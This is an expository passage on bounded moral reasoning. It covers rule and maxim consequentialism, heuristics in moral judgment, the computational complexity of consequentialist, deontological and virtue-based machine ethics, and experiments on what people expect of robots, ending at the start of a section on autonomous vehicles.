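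Agrawal and Danks use a case of Ross's to show the appeal of rule consequentialism. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. If the other consequences are equally good, an act-consequentialist must say the promise should be broken. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. A rule consequentialist can agree with him, because a society does better when its members keep their promises than when they break them for tiny gains.

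One objection is that this is *rule worship*, or following a rule even when one knows that breaking it would do more good. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains why critics find this inconsistent. Rule consequentialists value rules only for the good they do, yet sometimes require an act that does less good than an alternative.

A rule consequentialist could respond by adding exceptions. But if every case in which breaking a rule does more good becomes an exception, the rules require exactly what act consequentialism requires. Philosophers call this *collapse*. Long before that point, the rules would be too complicated to use. Hare illustrated the problem with a principle that ran to 43 words after only a few exceptions. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, presents the two objections as a dilemma in which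 the theory must either collapse or be inconsistent.

Brad Hooker answers the collapse objection by pointing out that people have to learn the rules. Complicated rules take more time and effort to teach, and nobody could rely on a promise if everyone broke promises for slight gains. The best rules are therefore fairly simple, and they include one that requires people to prevent disasters. He answers the inconsistency objection by arguing that one can accept the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions, without first being committed to maximising the good. These are good replies, but someone about to break a promise still has to judge how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster.

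### Two decisions about a maxim

Agrawal and Danks try to answer both objections by making rules part of the decision procedure instead of the criterion. They assume, for the sake of argument, that act consequentialism is the correct criterion. Under their *maxim consequentialism*, limited agents should use *maxims*, which are moral rules that they follow by default and may override when the stakes justify further thought.

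An agent who has a maxim first decides whether to reconsider it. She decides whether to override it only if she has reconsidered it.

Suppose that following the maxim has a value of 0. Overriding it is equally likely to gain 2*N* or to lose 2*N*, and the agent can find out which by thinking for a while. If she discovers a gain, she overrides the maxim and gets 2*N*. If she discovers a loss, she keeps the maxim and gets 0. The value of computation is therefore

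0.5 × 2*N* + 0.5 × 0 = *N*

She should think only if *N* is greater than the cost of thinking. In the following example, that cost is 5.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gain or loss from overriding | 2 | 2,000 |
| Value of computation | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 |
| Cost of thinking | 5 | 5 |
| What the agent should do | Follow the maxim at once | Think, and override the maxim if that brings a gain |

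The even odds are only for illustration. If overriding a maxim would be better only once in a hundred times, the value of computation in the high-stakes case falls to 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. Thinking is still worthwhile, but would not be if the possible gain were below 500. So the more reliable a maxim is, the higher the stakes must be to justify reconsidering it.

In one of Agrawal and Danks's examples, a friend asks where his weapon is, and you know but would prefer him not to have it. They think the case for stopping to consider a lie is closely balanced. If he has become ill and you believe he will use the weapon to hurt someone, the stakes far outweigh the effort of a moment's thought, so you should consider lying and may go on to lie.

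They answer the charge of rule worship by saying that an agent drops the maxim when the stakes justify thinking and the thinking favours an exception. They compare maxims to principles of chess such as "control the centre". A good player usually follows that principle, but gives up the centre if she sees a way to force checkmate in three moves. Because the exception follows from the calculation, they don't need a separate rule about disasters, as Hooker does.

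Their answer to collapse is that agents need precision only when a lot is at stake. Suppose quick thinking lowers the agent's utility by 5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, while thorough thinking lowers it by 50 and is always right. With even odds, the quick answer is worth 0.6*N* and the thorough one *N*, where *N* is the amount at stake. If *N* is 20, quick thinking gains 12 and loses 5, while thorough thinking gains 20 and loses 50. If *N* is 1,000, thorough thinking is clearly better. The agent can keep her maxims simple and work out the details of a case only when it matters.

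These answers work for the decision procedure, but they concede a good deal to act consequentialism, which remains the criterion. In Ross's promise case, maxim consequentialism implies that the agent should keep her promise if comparing the two outcomes would take her an hour. But Ross stipulates the figures, so an agent who knows them has no thinking left to save, and the theory then implies that she should break the promise for one extra unit of good. Anyone who agrees with Ross that she should still keep it will need a different theory.

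### Rules that guard against rare disasters

Some moral rules seem to be more than defaults, because people feel revulsion at the thought of breaking them. To explain this, Agrawal and Danks use an example from Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths's *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* (2014). Someone offers you a game of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. You have a 5/6 chance of a thrill worth 1 and a 1/6 chance of death, valued at −10⁹. The expected value is about −167 million, so you should refuse.

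Now suppose that you cannot calculate expected values and instead imagine a few possible outcomes, refusing if their average value is negative. Since death is so bad, you will refuse if you imagine it even once. If you imagine outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities, the chance that ten of them include a death is

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ = 83.85%

You would therefore accept the game about one time in six. To refuse 99.99% of the time, you would have to imagine 51 outcomes.

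Lieder and colleagues propose that people should imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. In their method, the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by the size of its value, whether good or bad. Death then has a weight of about 167 million and the thrill a weight of 5/6, so a single imagined outcome is almost certain to be death. (Agrawal and Danks print a formula that measures each value from the average. With only two outcomes, that formula would select each of them half the time, so the one-sample result depends on the simpler weighting.)

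The advantage is greater when the disaster is rarer. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu consider risks such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, where the chance of disaster may be one in a million. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster.

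This method distorts people's picture of the world. In the 2014 experiment, participants estimated how many of 1,000 American adults had experienced various events in the past year. They overestimated headaches by 6% on average and murder by a factor of 972. However, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learn about risks from experience typically choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, although this tendency is weaker when the events are also extreme.

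A strong moral aversion may work like weighted sampling, by bringing the worst outcome to mind first. Agrawal and Danks apply this idea to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Participants in Haidt's research condemned them but struggled to say why. Agrawal and Danks argue that incest usually carries a risk of grave harm, so a strong aversion to it is sensible. The story removes the harm, but people would gain so little from deciding whether to make an exception that they reasonably apply the usual rule. Agrawal and Danks predict that people would reconsider if incest were the only way to save the world.

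This is a plausible explanation of the participants' first reaction. It is a less convincing explanation of why many did not change their minds when an interviewer pressed them for reasons, because by then they had begun to think. They may have doubted that the story was harmless, as other psychologists have suggested. The model also takes an agent's values and probabilities as given. Someone who wrongly believes that a minority group is dangerous will imagine disasters just as readily, so the strength of an aversion is poor evidence that it is justified.

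### Simple rules in social settings

Agrawal and Danks derive their rules from a calculation of costs and benefits. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, starts from the rules people actually use. He argues that much moral behaviour comes from simple *social heuristics*, which are often unconscious and which people also use for choices that have nothing to do with morality. (He uses "satisficing" broadly, for any strategy that ignores some information and does not try to optimise.) He describes four heuristics:

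- If there is a default, do nothing about it.
- Do what most of your peers do.
- Divide resources equally.
- Be kind at first, then copy what the other person did last.

The effects of these rules depend on the environment. At the time of Gigerenzer's article, about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans were potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of people in France and Austria. The main difference was the law, which generally required Americans and Germans to opt in but made the French and Austrians donors unless they opted out. Appeals to people's knowledge or conscience did little. A Dutch campaign sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million, with practically no effect.

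An online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein supports this explanation. They asked Americans to imagine moving to a new state and confirming or changing their donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when that was the default, and about half as many did when it was not. Changing the default took no effort, so laziness cannot be the whole explanation. Drivers choosing car insurance behaved similarly. In Pennsylvania, where the more expensive policy was the default, 79% bought it, compared with 30% in New Jersey, where it was not.

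The percentages exaggerate what a change in the law can achieve, because an opt-out system counts everyone who has done nothing as a potential donor. Actual donation rates were 25–30% higher in opt-out countries, after adjusting for other differences such as the number of fatal road accidents. That is still a large benefit for patients who need organs.

Following a rule faithfully can also defeat its purpose. Suppose that parents have three children, born three years apart, and each day divide their time equally among those under 18. The eldest has three years alone with them, three years with half their time and twelve with a third of it, which equals 8.5 years of their full attention. The youngest gets the same total, but the middle child is never alone with them and gets only 7. Gigerenzer points out, without these figures, that a rule that treats children equally every day can treat them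 unequally over their childhood.

Gigerenzer's darkest example is the rule "if a person is an authority, follow requests". In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a researcher told participants to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The participants did not know that the stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted had predicted that about one person in a thousand would obey. Milgram ran the studies partly because he did not believe the concentration camp guards who said they had only followed orders, and the results changed his mind about how strongly a situation can influence behaviour. Gigerenzer adds that explaining such behaviour does not justify it.

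The same heuristic is useful to a junior doctor with a competent supervisor, and it resembles the guide "do what your predecessor did", which helped Sue choose a drug. Whether it is safe depends on who gives the orders. Gigerenzer concludes that improving people's environment is sometimes more effective than trying to improve their characters.

He also argues that simple rules can beat complex ones, and he extends this argument to moral choices. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. With 50 funds, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to do better than equal division, because estimates from shorter records contain too much error. By analogy, a person who tries to calculate the consequences of every act may do less good than one who follows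 a simple rule.

This is a strong argument against maximising as a decision procedure, but not against maximising as a criterion. We can tell that equal division did well only by measuring the returns. Gigerenzer says that his theory does not prescribe moral goals. A government could use it to learn how to get more organ donors, but would need a separate argument for wanting them.

### When moral rules misfire

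In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, a reply to Gigerenzer, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argues that people do use heuristics in moral matters and that these sometimes lead them into error. A rule that works well in familiar cases can come to seem like a universal principle, and people then apply it where the reasons for it are absent.

An experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff shows how this might happen. Participants chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although it was almost twice as dangerous. When the choice did not involve an airbag, people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk, so they had understood the numbers. Punishing those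 who betray our trust is usually sensible, but applying that rule to an airbag, which cannot be disloyal, led participants to choose the more dangerous car.

Errors are harder to demonstrate when people disagree about the goal. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had caused harm. Most participants, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to stop production and leave only less safe products on the market. A consequentialist will see this as a misapplied rule, but someone who thinks that punishment should fit the wrong will see a correctly applied principle. A judge may also reasonably leave the effects on the market to legislators. The airbag experiment is better evidence of error because its participants presumably shared the goal of staying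 alive.

A rule that leads to clear errors may still be worth keeping because, as Sunstein allows, people might make more mistakes if they judged each case on its merits. His warning matters most for philosophers who test theories with strange imaginary cases, since a rule learned from ordinary life is least likely to work in such cases.

### The risks of reconsidering a rule

Under maxim consequentialism, people should think again when the stakes are high, which seems to remedy misfiring rules. But they must first estimate the stakes, and this could restart the regress of deciding how to decide.

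Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate the value of computation. They point to evidence that chess players and others adjust how much they think according to what they stand to gain, and they leave open whether people do this with further heuristics. A cue such as "somebody could get hurt" takes almost no effort to notice and would stop the regress, but it would miss some cases. If your friend shows no sign of illness when he asks for his weapon, you might tell him where it is without stopping to think, however dangerous he is.

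A second problem is that people may reason badly once they do reconsider. In Agrawal and Danks's calculation, thinking always reveals the truth, so apart from its cost it can never do harm. Suppose instead that a rule is right in nine cases out of ten. Breaking it gains 100 in the tenth case and loses 100 in the others. An accurate thinker gains 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average by reconsidering. Now take someone who recognises every real exception but also talks herself into a false one in 20% of the cases where the rule is right. Her average result is

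0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = −8

She would do better never to reconsider the rule, even if thinking took no time. With these numbers, reconsidering does harm whenever she invents an exception in more than one in nine cases where the rule is right. If she knew how biased she was, she could discount her conclusions, but people often cannot see their own bias, as the studies of auditors showed.

Evidence that Agrawal and Danks cite in their favour strengthens this worry. In the *dictator game*, one participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. People tend to give away a smaller share as the sum rises, perhaps $5 out of $10 but $200 out of $500. Maxim consequentialism predicts this, because larger sums make it more worthwhile to reconsider the norm of fairness. But larger sums also give people more reason to find an excuse for keeping the money. The results cannot show whether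 people were thinking more carefully or just more selfishly, and Agrawal and Danks say they are not defending the choice morally.

People with a lot at stake personally have reason to think carefully, but they also have reason to distrust their conclusions. This supports treating some rules as closed to reconsideration, such as a judge's rule against hearing a relative's case. However, a closed rule will occasionally forbid an act that would prevent a disaster. Letting somebody with nothing to gain decide on exceptions would reduce this problem, but only when there is time to ask.

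### Whether moral rules are only approximations

Deontologists can accept everything above about saving thought and still deny that "do not kill the innocent" is an estimate of what usually has the best consequences. Hare's archangel, who can think without limit, makes the disagreement clear. He does not need maxims, so the maxim consequentialist would let him kill whenever it did more good. A deontologist would say that the archangel must not kill the innocent either.

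Agrawal and Danks say their method would work with other criteria of rightness. A deontologist might, for example, rank her duties in a default order and reconsider the order only when the stakes are high enough. This could help someone with conflicting duties and little time. It does not suit a duty she believes has no exceptions, because no amount of thinking could justify overriding it.

For consequentialists too, following a sensible rule can lead to a wrong act. If you truthfully tell your friend where his weapon is and he unexpectedly shoots someone, telling him was wrong by the act-consequentialist criterion. But you have an excuse, because you followed a good maxim and had no reason to reconsider it. Milgram's participants have a weaker excuse. Obeying a researcher is usually harmless and saves thought, but they believed they were giving a stranger dangerous shocks, which was reason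 enough to stop and think.

The excuse also depends on whose interests the agent counts. A landlord who rejects every applicant from a poor district may save himself hours of checking references, but a consequentialist must also count the harm to the reliable tenants he turns away.

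## How much moral theory a machine can compute

Moral rules save thought, and how much they save depends on how much a moral theory would otherwise require. For a machine, this can be studied mathematically using *computational complexity theory*, which classifies problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows as the problems get larger.

### How difficulty grows

Hospital software that may prescribe any combination of ten drugs has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 options, and with twenty drugs it has 1,048,575. This growth is *exponential*, since each extra drug roughly doubles the number of options. Faster computers help little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could only add about ten drugs to the list and still compare every combination in the same time.

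Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class *P* contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, a hospital may need a given number of nurses for a night shift, no two of whom have quarrelled. A proposed shift is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

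A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP-hardness therefore implies intractability only if P and NP are different classes. Almost all computer scientists believe they are, but the question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that the problem of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is undecidable. That result holds whether or not P equals NP.

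These labels, like Conitzer and Sandholm's results, concern only a problem's hardest cases. Even in those cases, a program can often find a solution close to the best. Suppose an aid agency has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and saves 66 lives, while projects B and C cost $5 million each and save 50 lives each. A program that funds projects in order of lives saved per dollar will choose A, leaving too little for B or C, and save 66 people instead of 100. Finding the best set of projects for a budget is NP-hard in general, but one quick method always saves at least half as many people as the best set would, and slower but still tractable methods can guarantee 99%.

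### Predicting and comparing consequences

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applies computational complexity theory to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. He mostly considers exact solutions, partly because accepting an approximation requires deciding how close is close enough. If the best act has a moral value of 100, for example, we cannot determine mathematically whether an act worth 50 is acceptable.

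His first problem makes the generous assumption that a consequentialist machine can consult an *oracle* that immediately returns the value of any plan's outcome. The machine only has to find the best plan. If a plan consists of a single act, the machine queries the oracle about each possible act and keeps track of the best one so far, so ten possible acts take ten queries.

Plans with several acts are harder because acts interact. Two drugs that each help a patient may kill her if taken together. If the value of one plan gives no information about the value of another, a machine must check every plan to be sure of finding the best one. With *n* possible acts, each used at most once, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans to check. The order of the acts can also matter, such as whether a drug is given before or after an operation, and then the number of plans grows even faster.

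| Acts available | Plans of one or two acts, ignoring order | Plans of any length, ignoring order | Plans of any length, counting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, the last entry would take about 210 years. This result holds whether or not P equals NP, because it concerns the number of questions the machine has to ask. It does assume that any set of acts might interact in any way. Real drugs do not interact so arbitrarily, and pharmacists keep lists of the combinations that matter. The result therefore shows that a consequentialist machine needs some knowledge of which acts interact, but it does not rule out finding the best plan.

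Real machines have no oracle and must predict consequences themselves. A common tool for this is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability on each link. Stenseke's example has eight variables. Public holidays and rain affect the staff at a railway station, staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway trolley, and a lever determines whether the trolley heads for five people or for one. A computer can easily work out the probabilities in a network this small.

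Calculating probabilities in a network of causes is NP-hard in general, because a network can encode the earlier task of checking whether a large set of beliefs is consistent. In that network, a fair coin decides whether each basic statement is true, and a final variable is true only if all the beliefs are true. The probability of that final variable is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so a program that could calculate probabilities quickly in every network could also check consistency quickly. Even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in the worst case. The calculation is fast if the causes form a simple chain, but Stenseke points out that a designer who simplifies a network to make it tractable may leave out causes that matter.

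A third group of problems involves decisions over time. Suppose a kindergarten has more children than babysitters. The manager learns what a child is doing only while somebody watches that child, and unwatched children may get into mischief. The general version of this problem, the *restless bandit*, is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The proof also rules out good approximations unless P equals PSPACE. If an agent cannot fully observe its surroundings and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

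### Following and justifying rules

Rules look much easier for a machine. "If the light is red, stop" takes one step once the machine has detected the red light. Stenseke notes that this speed depends on the machine recognising the situation correctly and on the response being right in every situation of that kind. "Do not harm others" is fairly easy to apply in a self-driving car, where it mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm children in many ways that it does not recognise. A machine could also satisfy this rule by doing nothing.

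Researchers have reached conflicting results about whether deontology is easier to compute than consequentialism. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius mention a 2005 analysis in which both take exponential time in the worst case. In another analysis, from 2020, a program can check a plan against deontological rules in time proportional to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Stenseke thinks any such comparison depends on what one takes the theories to require.

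He shows this with the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like them to treat you". A machine that checks each act against its own preferences needs one step for each pair of act and preference. But a judge who used this version could never send anyone to prison, because he would not want to go there himself. Checking the preferences of everyone affected avoids that problem. With two acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, this takes 2 × 5 × 8 billion = 80 billion steps, which a computer can manage. The real obstacle is knowing the preferences of 8 billion people.

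Finding out which rules are justified can be harder than following them. Stenseke models this as a search for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which nobody would gain by departing alone. Finding an equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. If people can coordinate on a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, a computer can find some stable arrangement quickly, but finding the best one is still NP-hard for most large games. This is a problem for rule consequentialists, who define right acts by the best rules. A society can easily discover that everyone should drive on the same side of the road, but it may never be able to show that its whole set of rules is the best.

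Limited computing power can also make agents behave better. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. As Stenseke reports, Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

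Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much computation agents can save by following rules. Their simulated world had ten situations, each with several possible acts valued between −40 and +40. The agents did not know these values at first, and each made 300 decisions.

- The first program tried every act in a situation, and from then on compared all the stored results each time it chose.
- The second program repeated any act that had turned out well enough. It was much faster, but settled for satisfactory results.
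- The third program explored like the first, then stored the best act as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the first program with one-twentieth of the computation.

The third program's rules resemble maxims, except that the program never reconsiders them. It doesn't need to, because the values in this world never change and the program always recognises which situation it is in. It also learns that an act is worth −40 by performing it, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. The experiment therefore shows how much computation a machine can save by storing conclusions, but not how it could reach them safely.

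### Learning to be virtuous

Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three theories to turn into a computing problem, since it is about character and human flourishing. Stenseke studies one part of it, the ability to learn from experience. Suppose a machine sees examples of acts that people have labelled "courageous" or "not courageous" and has to label new ones. It has a list of candidate rules for telling them apart. If one of those rules is right, and the examples are a random sample of the cases it will meet later, it needs at most about

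*n* = (1/ε) × ln(*K*/δ)

examples. Here *K* is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate it may have on new cases, and δ is the risk of ending up with a worse rule than that. With a million candidates, a 5% error rate and a 1% risk, *n* is 20 × ln(100,000,000), or about 369 examples. That is a surprisingly small number.

The number is small because the designer has already ruled out nearly every way of sorting situations. If situations differ in 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion kinds of situation and 2 to the power of a billion ways to sort them. By the same formula, a machine that considered all of these would need about 15 billion examples. That is more than the number of kinds of situation, so the machine would be memorising answers instead of learning a pattern. Stenseke concludes that the main moral difficulty is justifying the assumptions that make learning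 possible. People have to decide which features of a situation matter and label the examples.

Even when a few hundred examples are enough in principle, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard. Modern learning systems do far better in practice than such results suggest, and Stenseke acknowledges that theorists cannot fully explain why.

### Whether a perfect moral machine is possible

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that designers should aim for the best a machine can do with its resources. This is right if a perfect machine must find the exact answer to every problem that could arise under a theory, since some of those problems are undecidable. But it implies little about any particular machine. Stenseke notes that four possible acts give only 15 plans to check, and that the analysis may have limited relevance to systems such as self-driving cars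 and language models.

He also proposes a *Moral Tractability Thesis*, part of which is that a theory meant to guide agents should set them problems that are tractable with their resources. This resembles "ought implies can", applied to computation. A consequentialist who offers her theory only as a criterion of rightness can accept the thesis without changing her theory. The thesis is harder to accept for someone who tells a machine to maximise expected value and leaves it to work out how.

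### Breadth and depth

Complexity results tell a designer that a machine must leave something out, but not what. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, study this choice with a model in which people affect one another through a network. A machine can simplify the network by treating several people as a single group. *Breadth*, written *b*, is the number of people or groups that the machine represents separately plus the number of links between them. *Depth*, written *H*, is the number of steps into the future for which it traces the consequences of an act. The cost of a moral calculation is

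cost = α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ

The first term is the cost of representing the network, and the second is the cost of tracing consequences through it. The constants α and β are positive, and *p* is at least 1. If the machine has a budget *B*, the greatest depth it can afford is

*H* = (*B*/(β*b*) − α/β)^(1/*p*)

rounded down to a whole number. For illustration, let α and β be 1, *p* be 2 and the budget be 1,111.

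| Breadth | Greatest affordable depth |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10 |
| 22 | 7 |
| 44 | 4 |
| 220 | 2 |

A machine that considers more people therefore cannot look as far ahead. Kanwal and colleagues think this tradeoff explains some moral disagreements. Two people with the same values may disagree because one considers more people while the other follows the effects on a few people further into the future.

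### Whom to sanction

Their main example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a *connector*, who alone connects the two pairs. There are five people and six links, so the breadth is 11. Polarisation starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. People become more like those they are linked to. Welfare falls when people are polarised and when linked people disagree, and later effects count for less.

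Kanwal and colleagues compare three options in a model where a moderator can sanction people once, at the start. A sanction cuts a person's polarisation to 0.2 and their influence on others to a tenth. It also makes them resentful, which raises their polarisation again, and the resentment fades by only 5% per step. All three options have negative values because the model counts only harm.

| How far ahead the moderator looks | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
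|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| Depth 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

At depth 2, sanctioning the connector as well looks much better, because it quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. In the long run it is worse, because the connector's resentment spreads through all of the connector's links. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead therefore chooses an option that is worse by about 0.32. Kanwal and colleagues call this loss *regret*. (The depth-2 figures cover only the starting point and one later step. Adding the second later step, as their definition of depth requires, gives −0.372 and −0.177, so the ranking is the same.)

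Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the moderator's software treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it must sanction all three or none of them. Looking further ahead cannot help, because this grouping rules out the best option. But three groups are enough to represent the five people, provided that the connector has a group of their own.

The short-sighted choice, sanctioning the connector as well as the extremists, is still far better than doing nothing. In the long run it improves on inaction by 0.393, which is 55% of the 0.714 improvement from sanctioning only the extremists. A quick, shallow calculation may be worth acting on when there is no time for a deeper one.

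### What the model assumes

Kanwal and colleagues chose the cost formula for its simplicity and did not derive it from measurements of people or machines. It includes the computation needed to trace the effects of a course of action, but not the worst-case computation needed to search for the best one. This omission hardly matters in the example, because the moderator acts only once and has 32 possible sets of people to sanction, including the empty set. A moderator who could choose a new set at each of ten steps would face 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, courses of action. Greater depth may therefore require much more computation than the formula suggests, unless the problem has a structure that makes the search easier.

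The model also does not count the computation needed to choose how to simplify. The rule that selects a breadth and depth takes the complete state of the world as its input, yet the machine simplifies because it cannot handle that much detail. A real moderator would again face the problem of deciding how to decide, because it would need to suspect that resentment lasts a long time to know that depth 2 is too shallow.

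The model also assumes that a fixed welfare function gives the true moral value of every outcome. The only reason it includes against sanctioning the connector is that resentment will spread. If resentment faded quickly, the model could recommend the sanction whether or not the connector had done anything wrong. Deontologists would reject this assumption because they would want to know what the connector did before considering the effects on welfare.

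The same assumption weakens the paper's suggestion that ethical theories are strategies for saving computation. On that view, utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, contractualists consider a few people in great depth, and virtuous people rely on habits that need no calculation at the time. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures. But their contractualist also judges a policy by how it treats the worst-off person, which is a different aim from the utilitarian's rather than a way to reach it with less computation. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Even with unlimited computing power, the utilitarian would prefer the first, for its total of 11 against 10, and this contractualist would prefer the second.

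Regret compares a limited agent with an imagined agent that has no limits, the kind of idealised standard that theories of bounded rationality were meant to replace. The idealised agent makes no difference, however, when two limited machines are compared. Each machine's regret is the best possible value minus the value the machine achieves, so the best possible value cancels out when one regret is subtracted from the other. Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as a reduction in average regret on the same budget, which amounts to getting better results on that budget. This is close to bounded optimality. The measure of the results is still idealised, since it includes all future effects.

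### Whose limits should count

Most work in machine ethics borrows its standards from theories about people. In *Robots are not ethical like people*, Mabaso (2020) observes that philosophers wrote the main ethical theories with human agents in mind. He proposes that robots learn by imitating people whom society admires morally. Kanwal and colleagues warn that if human moral judgments reflect the limits of human memory and reasoning, a machine that copies the judgments will copy the limits too. They would prefer machines whose moral reasoning expands as their resources grow.

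The danger of copying human limits depends on which judgments the machine copies. A tired moderator's snap decision reflects those limits much more than a panel's decision after a week on the case does. Human judgments also contain information about what matters to people, which a machine cannot get by calculating for longer. The model of the social network does not explain where its welfare function comes from.

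Another approach is to fit the moral code to the agent. In *The responsibility of bounded agents*, Lewis describes a long-term goal of developing a moral code that varies with an agent's computational architecture. It would cover people and machines with very different abilities, and could help answer questions about the responsibility of people with impaired self-control. The proposal suits people fairly well because they did not choose how much they can hold in memory, but a machine's designers choose its memory, sensors and thinking time. If weaker machines had fewer duties, a company could reduce its product's duties by buying cheaper hardware. The obvious remedy is to judge the machine's program by the hardware it runs on, and judge the designers separately for choosing that hardware.

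Machines' limits also change much faster than people's. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

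This weakens rules justified only by the effort that thinking takes. In the earlier low-stakes example, reconsidering a maxim had a benefit of 1 and required an effort of 5. If the effort fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about 0.38, and the same agent should then stop and think. A designer who gives a machine such rules should therefore expect to review them often.

Some rules remain useful even as computing gets cheaper. Machines still need rules for urgent decisions, because cheaper computing is not always faster. Rules that protect against biased reasoning also remain useful, as do rules that let other people predict what a machine will do. Cheaper computing also makes exponential problems only slightly easier. With 13 times as much computing power, a program that compares every combination of acts can handle only three more acts.

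### What people expect of robots

Psychologists have tested whether people apply the same moral norms to robots as to humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a runaway train that would kill four people unless someone diverted it towards a single person. Participants were more likely to expect a robot than a human to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing.

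Later experiments complicated this result. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and colleagues added pictures of the robot. Participants judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but did not judge a human-looking robot differently. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States, so the difference is not unique to Americans.

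*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a military dilemma in which a missile strike on terrorists would endanger a child. Of the participants who were willing to judge machines morally, more than 80% said the agent should launch the strike, whether it was a human pilot, a drone or an AI system. But participants blamed the human pilot and the machines differently for their decisions. The researchers think this is because people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command that can justify a decision, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

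These experiments do not show that people expect more of machines because machines can compute more. In the train story, all the facts are known and the arithmetic is trivial, so a human could work out the consequences as easily as a robot. The effect of the pictures also counts against that explanation, since making a robot look more human does not change how much it can compute. A better test would describe a problem like Adelaida's, which a machine could solve in time but a person could not, and ask participants what each ought to have done.

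## Machines that must act on partial information

In the trolley problem, everyone knows who will die on each track. A self-driving car has to act without such knowledge. Its sensors may miss a child behind a parked van, and it can only predict what other drivers will do. A faster computer would improve its predictions but would not help its sensors detect the child.

### Driving without known outcomes

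In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out that in dilemmas like the train story, a collision is certain and only its severity is in question. Engineers usually try to make collisions unlikely, regardless of who might be in them. Ordinary driving involves both probability and severity. A car that moves half a metre away from a truck may come half a metre closer to a cyclist, which redistributes risk even if no collision occurs.

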